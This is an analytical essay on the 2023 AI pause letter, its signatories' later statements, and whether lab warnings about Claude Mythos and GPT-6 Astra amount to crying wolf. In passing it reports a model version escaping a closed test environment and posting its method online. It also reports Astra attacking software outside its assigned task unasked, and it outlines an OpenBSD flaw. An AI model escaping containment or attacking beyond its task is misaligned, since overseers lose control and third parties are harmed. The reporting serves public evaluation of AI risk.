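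Albergotti asked whether the trend towards smaller, more efficient models was encouraging. Tegmark found it "even more scary" and compared it to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase. He said the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so powerful AI must be possible with far less hardware. He was right that capable models would need less computing power, as Phi-4 and the DeepSeek models later showed. But he did not say how a pause on "ever more gigantic models" would deal with small ones.

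### Aguirre's turn to lawmakers

Anthony Aguirre, who ran the institute with Tegmark, said in the same press release that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". The institute wanted governments to register large concentrations of computing power and audit powerful systems. It also wanted to require developers to get a licence, which they could do only by proving that a system was safe.

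On the letter's first anniversary, in March 2024, Aguirre called its proposals "more urgent than ever". He complained that the laboratories had sped up, and considered regulation, above all the European Union's AI Act, the year's main gain. He also argued that people could get most of AI's benefits from narrower, more controllable systems, without building giant ones.

A year after the 2023 letter, Aguirre had become more pessimistic about the companies. The letter had called on laboratories to pause, and on governments to intervene only if that failed. He now concluded that the leading developers were committed mainly to speed and their own competitive advantage, so safety "will have to be imposed from the outside". That is a sensible lesson, since no laboratory accepted the voluntary request, though he did not present it as a correction. He did not discuss whether GPT-4 had been the right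 level at which to pause, although Claude 3 Opus had narrowly overtaken it less than a month earlier.

### What early signatories had hoped for

Tegmark's statement that he had never expected a pause came when the six months were almost over, so a sceptic could take it for an excuse. Earlier, in the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had asked some of the first signatories why they signed. They wrote their paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), for a course, and it was not peer reviewed.

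They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, mostly in April and early May. People without time for an interview could fill in a form, which had separate questions on whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

Almost none of the signatories interviewed had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and none was strongly confident that one was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Opinions differed more on whether a pause was desirable. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision", while more than a few others doubted that it was the right step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed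 with almost every line" of the letter but valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

Most of these signatories had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Reiner hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Most worried about problems such as false information, fraud and lost jobs, and did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. James Koppel, a software specialist, was an exception. He thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

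The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec admit that it is biased. About three quarters of their emails produced nothing, and people connected with MIT were more likely to be asked. The answers are still useful because of their date. With more than four months of the requested period left, the signatories already said they did not expect a pause, so they were not simply making excuses for a missed deadline. The study can't show what the letter's authors expected, but it does show that the number of signatures, more than 30,000 by September, is poor evidence of how many experts thought GPT-4 was the right place to stop.

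### Bengio, Russell, Marcus, Wozniak and Harari

The institute's September 2023 press release included statements from several well-known signatories, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both of whom the institute had consulted on the letter's text. Bengio called the growing alarm of the previous six months "the correct reaction" and urged governments to act quickly. Russell recalled a story he had made up, in which aliens email humanity to announce their arrival and receive an out-of-office reply. After the letter, he wrote, governments had come back to the office and read the email.

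The historian Yuval Noah Harari also compared AI to approaching aliens, and warned that people might lose control of the planet "within a few years" unless they made AI safe. Three years later this has not happened, but his warning was conditional and his deadline too vague to judge it by. Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, was more worried about people. He expected the "worst actors in our society" to turn AI into a weapon, and wanted a law that held people responsible for what their systems did.

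Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of language models, was the least satisfied. He saw "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws, no company that had committed to disclosing its training data and no solution to models making things up. He remained at least as concerned as he had been in March. He was right about new laws in the United States and the European Union, although China's rules on generative AI had taken effect in August.

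All five stood by their warnings, but the institute chose and published the statements, and a signatory who regretted signing was unlikely to send one. None of the five mentioned GPT-4 or said whether he had expected a pause. They also had different harms in mind, so later evidence of fraud and propaganda supports what Wozniak wrote but has little bearing on Harari's fear of losing the planet.

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the institute, gave the explanation closest to Tegmark's. He said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded.

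### Musk and Mostaque

Elon Musk is a special case among the signatories because his own company went far beyond the letter's threshold. He incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and announced it in July. He said then that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Less than two years after the letter, xAI released Grok-3, which was trained with many times GPT-4's compute.

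A person can consistently want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone, and Tegmark described the other company leaders this way. But a pause at GPT-4's level would also have given a new company time to catch up with OpenAI. Musk's public remarks are consistent with both wanting everyone to stop and wanting time to catch up.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in frontier AI. Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026) reported that Musk replied, "Dario is right," and noted that xAI trailed the two leading companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, but The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* reported no such promise from Musk. Minval Politika's *Маск забил тревогу из-за ИИ* reported that Musk also reposted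 his August 2014 message that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He used that message, rather than the pause letter, to show that he had seen the danger early.

Emad Mostaque was running Stability AI when he signed. He wrote on Twitter at the time that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea and did not agree with everything in the letter. That makes his reservations more convincing than any voiced after the pause had failed. In April 2023 Stability released its own language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They were far less capable than GPT-4, so the pause would not have affected them. He resigned as chief executive in March 2024 and has said much less in public about the letter than Musk.

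### From GPT-4 to superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute issued a new appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be developed safely and controllably. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* defines it as a system that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". About 134,000 people have signed the statement, including Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari. Russell said the proposal was not really a ban, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

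Superintelligence does not exist yet, so the safe use of today's models is not evidence against the new statement. Its limit is harder to enforce than the 2023 letter's. Readers knew which model the letter meant, even if they could not measure it, but an inspector cannot tell before a training run whether the resulting model will outperform everyone at nearly everything. The new limit is closer to the danger the institute fears most, and unlike the pause letter, the statement specifies when the prohibition should end.

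In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Tegmark said this was the "perfect time" for safeguards because nobody had built superintelligence yet. He repeated an example from the 2023 letter, human cloning, to show that society can give up a profitable technology. He did not mention GPT-4. His timeline had also shifted. In September 2023 he had cited a forecast of human-level AI in 2026 and thought it was quite likely very close. In 2025 he said AI was still well below human level at some tasks, and that experts' estimates for superintelligence ranged from two to ten years. Both times he added that he did not know.

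In March 2026 the institute joined a coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose other endorsers included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, Christian organisations and the campaign group Pause AI. The institute describes a choice between AI that replaces people in more and more roles, which concentrates power in unaccountable institutions, and AI that strengthens people's abilities and communities. That choice is closer to the 2023 letter's question about jobs than to its request for a pause in training runs.

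The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which accompanied the declaration, surveyed 1,004 likely American voters. More than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, and few would choose less accountability, so the result is weak evidence of how many would support a pause with real drawbacks.

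By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute was concentrating on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic had just warned about this and raised the possibility of a slowdown. In reply, the institute's *Statement* (2026) recalled the 2023 letter and said, "It was not heeded." It quoted the letter's four questions about the future but left out GPT-4 and the six-month pause. Aguirre, by then president and chief executive, called a pause or slowdown in "certain developmental pathways" crucial. On 28 September the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

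The institute still defends the letter but has quietly dropped GPT-4 as the threshold, with good reason, since dozens of models have passed that level and no laboratory can now stop there. If the institute only wanted development to wait for oversight, the threshold should rise as the most capable models improve, and it has nothing to retract. If it thought that anything stronger than GPT-4 was dangerous, the change is a retreat. It has not said which it meant.

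### What the laboratories' employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of leading AI companies, eventually had 1,386 signatures. It succeeds the pause letter only in subject, because it represents the companies' staff rather than the institute. The employees warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time". Like the institute in 2023, they said that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, and they said the same of countries.

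Their much smaller request was for the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they named no model, amount of compute or date. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, therefore overstated the request by reporting that they had urged the government to slow development. Fortune (2026) more accurately described tools to slow it "if it ever becomes necessary".

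Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever, who also added a comment, among the signatories. All three had put their names to the GPT-2 announcement in 2019. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, and wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Tegmark had claimed much the same purpose for the pause letter. Another commenter cautioned that a badly implemented system could make things worse.

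The milder request probably made the letter easier for company leaders to sign, as it had with the extinction statement of May 2023. Fortune noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic signed that statement but had not signed the pause letter. But the 2026 letter also came a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face intrusion, and by then the models were far more capable than in 2023.

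### Which explanations date from March 2023

The institute's staff wrote their FAQ of 31 March 2023 when a pause was still possible, so it is a useful check on later accounts.

| Later explanation | What the institute had said in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Competition kept companies from pausing | The same, in both the letter and the FAQ |
| The letter succeeded by getting politicians to act | That a pause could "help channel the political will" |
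| The main goal was to make the debate respectable | That the "central hope" was for companies to pause and coordinate |
| The organisers never expected an immediate pause | Nothing about how likely a pause was |
| A pause should last until models meet safety standards | That it should last at least six months, while experts wrote safety rules |
| The danger lies in superintelligence and recursive self-improvement | Fears of "nonhuman minds" that replace us, but a line drawn at GPT-4 |

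Tegmark's explanation about competition is the best supported, because the Future of Life Institute had already given it in the FAQ. Struckman and Kupiec recount that he made the same argument on Lex Fridman's podcast in April 2023, where he blamed the race on Moloch, a monster in an Allen Ginsberg poem. The claim about political will is also genuine, but in March the institute said the pause would help with political will, and by September Tegmark was treating the political response as the letter's success.

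His account of the main goal is less convincing. He could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, so the "central hope" does not contradict his statement that he never expected companies to stop. But he later said the key goal was public debate, whereas the FAQ had put a pause first. He may have been speaking for himself and the FAQ for the institute. Even so, someone who read only the letter and the FAQ in March 2023 would have thought the institute was seriously trying to stop the training runs.

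The letter would also have been less effective if its organisers had said openly that they did not expect a pause. Campaigners often ask for more than they expect to get, and that is not dishonest. But the public then cannot tell which parts of the warning to take literally, and this letter's request was very specific.

Neither Tegmark nor Aguirre admits in these statements to an error about the danger, the choice of GPT-4 or the decision to ask for six months. Sam Altman, by comparison, has called OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 "misplaced". The institute came closest to such an admission in the FAQ, before anything had gone wrong. It wrote that it assumed human-level AI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

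The letter's authors are as worried about losing control as they were in 2023, though they have changed their threshold and Tegmark now gives a different account of what their goal was. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposed the pause, wrote in June 2026 that "most AI doomers have retreated" from predicting extinction to predicting the end of human jobs. That is wrong about the letter's authors. Aguirre warned that same month of a "runaway to superintelligence" that could threaten humanity's future, and the fear about jobs was already in the 2023 letter.

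## Whether these warnings amount to crying wolf

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as the Claude Mythos Preview it had restricted in April. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter three years earlier, thought the company had fooled everyone. He wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that three of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic and had been repeating a routine of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years.

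His complaint contains the usual argument for the crying-wolf charge:

- The same people keep issuing the warnings.
- They make the same kind of claim each time.
- The earlier claims proved false.
- So the public should believe the next one less.

### Whether they were the same people

Marcus is right that GPT-2 and Mythos involved some of the same people, namely Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark. Clark did much of the work of explaining GPT-2 to the public. According to The Decoder, he testified to the US Congress in June 2019 and presented the staged release as a prototype for responsible behaviour.

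There is much less overlap between the people behind the GPT-2 announcement and those behind the pause letter. Daniela Amodei did not sign the letter, and press lists of its prominent signatories include none of the other six people named on the GPT-2 announcement. The clearest link is Connor Leahy, who withheld his own copy of GPT-2 and later signed the letter. The Future of Life Institute was asking companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, so it makes little sense to judge the institute and the companies on a shared record. Marcus also signed the letter, so he would share the blame if it failed.

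Some developers have warned about both misuse and extinction. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He and Dario Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Their record of warning about misuse is relevant to their general judgement, but what happened after GPT-2's release can't refute their claim about superhuman AI, because neither of them made that claim about GPT-2.

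### How misuse turns into catastrophe in the retelling

Anthropic restricted Mythos because people might use it to break into computers. The Day's *New AI tool that's scaring its creators* introduced the story with the question "Will humans lose control?" and added that some people feared what the tool might mean "for our species". Marcus, a sceptic, made the same leap from hacking to the end of the world. His first objection to the April warning was that "the world has not ended", which would have been true even after a wave of computer break-ins.

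People who take the warnings seriously also exaggerate them. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* argued that Amodei's warnings should not be dismissed, but it opened by repeating that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI's announcement did not use that phrase. In 2019, The Next Web had proposed "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator" as a more accurate headline.

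Developers and campaigners have contributed to the confusion. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it also published a 244-page system card, a document describing a model's tests and failures. According to The Decoder, the card described how an earlier version had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. That was a small loss of control, and Anthropic considered such risks manageable. But a journalist who read about the escape and the restricted release on the same day could easily assume that the escape was the reason for the restriction. The pause letter had encouraged a similar mistake by listing different kinds of fears together.

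Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) shows how a developer's story spread. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described an alarming test but left out the prompts and help that people had given the model, and public figures such as Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the story. The article suggests that companies may publish such accounts because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". That doesn't establish OpenAI's motive, but anyone who heard the story without learning of the human help would have overestimated what GPT-4 could do by itself.

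### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed that Mythos was very good both at finding flaws in programs and at writing exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to do something the program's owner would not allow. They said that it had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

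One example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers number the data they send each other, and the receiver reports which parts have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, but it did not check the starting number in these reports. An attacker could send a number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat it as both before the gap and after everything received so far. It would then delete the only entry on its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. The search that found the flaw took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

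In the most striking comparison, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) confirmed in May, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that this skill was one of the main reasons for the limited release. They were most concerned that Mythos could combine small steps into a complete attack.

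Carlini and colleagues admitted that outsiders would find some of this hard to verify. Software makers had repaired less than 1% of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Instead, the team published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its secret reports. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a document, and nobody can later write a different document that produces the same code. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw, so that people could check whether it had the evidence in April.

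The team also had outside contractors review 198 of the model's reports. In 89% of them, the contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had. But Anthropic was paying the contractors, and they had not reviewed the thousands of other reports.

### What sceptics objected to

Marcus was less dismissive in April than in June. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint", though he bet that Mythos was less dangerous than the company claimed. Soon afterwards he decided that "we were played". In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that Anthropic had made the test too easy, that open models could already do much of the same work, and that Mythos was only somewhat better than its predecessors.

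His first objection is that the Firefox test ran without sandboxing, a barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The 181 exploits would therefore not have given an attacker control of an ordinary user's machine. *Against credulous AI hype* adds that Mythos fully succeeded in 72% of attempts but nearly always used the same two flaws, which had since been repaired. When Anthropic removed them, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

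This makes the result much less impressive, but 4.4% is still several times Opus 4.6's rate with all the flaws available. Carlini and colleagues also described a different browser exploit in which Mythos combined four flaws and did escape the sandbox. If that account is accurate, Marcus's objection applies to the Firefox test but not to everything Anthropic reported.

The objection about open models came mainly from AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools. AISLE showed small open models the code containing Anthropic's example flaws, and they recognised several of the flaws. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, used this result to argue that Mythos was not a major advance, and Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, said that many smaller models were just as capable. Recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it in a whole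 program, but small models are cheap to run, so defenders could run many of them over all the code.

Others doubted Anthropic's motives. NewsX's *Mythos drama Meta AI chief scientist Yann LeCun comments on Mythos AI* reported that LeCun, who had left Meta at the end of 2025, called the affair "BS from self-delusion". Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* summarises the views of two more critics. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found the announcement vague, said it lacked the measurements needed to check its claims, and wondered whether it was meant to attract investment. The technology investor David Sacks accused Anthropic of a history of "scare tactics".

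Khlaaf's complaint is the most useful of these because it is about something Anthropic could fix. LeCun and Sacks judged the company, and they may be right, but their judgement is of little help in assessing what the model can do.

### What outsiders found

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos that month. In one test, models had to break into a simulated company network by completing 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. According to its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

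With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also got stuck on a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

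The institute called Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models", and its caution was about defended networks. Planet Earth and Beyond wrote that the institute had found a smaller leap than Anthropic claimed, but the institute did not compare its findings with Anthropic's claims.

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos, which the institute tested in May, finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners had been using this version since April. Some sceptics had noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos, but these comparisons often used the earlier, weaker version or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

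Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (range 3 to 13 months). Most of these benchmarks test how well a model writes exploits, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and the same spending on older models might also have uncovered many flaws.

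Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, but four were false alarms and the other was minor. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the AI tools the project had used before. The fairest reading of the evidence seems to be Epoch AI's, which is that the sceptics had a point about finding flaws but the model's abilities were not just "hype".

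### What the June release shows

In April, Anthropic had said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to offer models of that class later. In the passage Willison quoted, the company said it first needed safeguards to "detect and block the model’s most dangerous outputs" and would try them on a less risky Opus model.

The June release broadly followed this plan. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Marcus was wrong to treat the release as an admission that the April warning was false, because Anthropic had warned about a model without adequate safeguards, which is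 not what it released to the public.

However, the release doesn't prove that the warning was right. Anthropic had not said how well the safeguards needed to work, and it decided for itself that they were ready. Two months is also a short time to repair thousands of flaws. If Fable 5 causes no serious harm, its safeguards could be working, or the underlying model could never have been very dangerous.

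The launch of GPT-5.5 is better evidence for the sceptics. The model was fairly close to Mythos in ability, and Epoch AI put it about three months ahead of the trend, yet no disaster followed. That counts against a claim that any model near that level would cause immediate chaos, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos itself. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July also make it harder to dismiss the general fear of hacking by AI.

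### GPT-2, Mythos and Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it. The 2025 version of the policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, describes a model at this level as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It requires strong safeguards for such a model even during development.

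| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse feared | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam | Attacks on software and networks | Attacks on software and networks |
| Main evidence at first | Sample texts and language tests | Repaired flaws and counts of exploits | A rating against a published threshold |
| Outside tests | Began about three months later | Published the same month | Published the same month |
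| Condition for wider release | None | Better safeguards, with no pass mark | Safeguards required by an existing policy |
| Release | Full weights after nine months | Similar model with safeguards after two months | Limited rollout, with the full hacking abilities for a small group |

Anthropic's warning was far more specific than OpenAI's in 2019. Anyone could read about the OpenBSD flaw and check that it was real, whereas nobody could check a forecast that people would use GPT-2 for propaganda. Anthropic also gave a condition for wider release, though a vague one. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* shows that people outside the company were also concerned. According to The Decoder, the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman had noticed before the announcement that AI-written reports of flaws had suddenly changed from obvious nonsense to something useful.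 He was not talking about Mythos, so this was evidence of a general trend.

OpenAI published the threshold for Astra's rating before it trained the model, which made it harder for the company to invent a danger to suit the product. But OpenAI wrote the policy, applied it and could change it, so the threshold is still weaker than one set by an independent regulator.

The Next Web reported on 28 September that an outside tester, the AI Security Institute, had also tested Astra on simulated tasks with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on software that other organisations relied on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside the task. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were only simulated, but the result supports OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as more dangerous than its predecessors.

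OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after announcing the model's "Critical" rating. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Under the policy, a "Critical" rating calls for stronger protection but does not permanently ban release. Readers who take "Critical" to mean "too dangerous to release" will probably think OpenAI has cried wolf again.

### What repeated alarms cost

The crying-wolf charge can hold even if some of the earlier warnings were true. Most people never read the hedges or the release conditions. They hear a company express alarm, see the product go on sale and notice no disaster. If this happens often enough, they may ignore a later warning that is serious and well supported.

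There is evidence for this effect with weather warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in American regions where a larger share of warnings had been false. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a tornado warning is clearly right or wrong within hours, while it is harder to tell whether a warning about the gradual spread of fake text has failed.

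General concern about AI has not collapsed. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. But these figures don't measure trust in warnings, and people can worry about AI while distrusting the companies that warn them about it.

Developers can also benefit from issuing warnings. A warning about a model's power advertises it, and Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation rose after the Mythos announcement. Strict rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply. Withholding a model normally means losing sales, which counts against self-interest as a motive, but Planet Earth and Beyond cited an OpenAI memo claiming that Anthropic was short of computing power. If so, Anthropic may have lost fewer sales than it seemed, though OpenAI is a competitor.

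Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. In June the US government blocked foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reported that LeCun compared this to banning the printing press. He had already dismissed the fear of Mythos in April. Anthropic's warnings may have made the government more willing to act, but there is no proof that they caused the ban.

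Critics of such warnings have also misjudged risks. Ryan Khurana called the alarm over open image generators a moral panic a year before the Internet Watch Foundation documented their criminal use. He objected mainly to restricting the models, so the foundation's findings don't refute his whole argument. But if false alarms make people who warn less credible, mistaken reassurance should do the same to people who dismiss warnings.

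A friend told Marcus in April that outsiders could not tell real concern from marketing, so governments needed to oversee releases. That is a better conclusion than ignoring the next warning. People who distrust a company should give its claims less weight, but their distrust matters much less when someone else ran the test.

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% belief that a new model is seriously dangerous. A trusted company is eight times as likely to announce a danger if it is real. A distrusted company announces dangers almost regardless, so its announcement is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. An independent test is ten times as likely to give a worrying result if the model is dangerous. With these invented numbers, the reader's belief becomes:

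| | After the announcement | After the announcement and the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted company | 47% | 90% |
| Distrusted company | 14% | 63% |

Without the test, distrust of the company cuts the reader's belief that the model is dangerous by more than two thirds, but with it the reader should think the model is probably dangerous whichever company made it. In the case of Mythos, someone who distrusts Anthropic has good reason to discount the thousands of flaws that outsiders could not inspect in April, but much less reason to discount the AI Security Institute's results.
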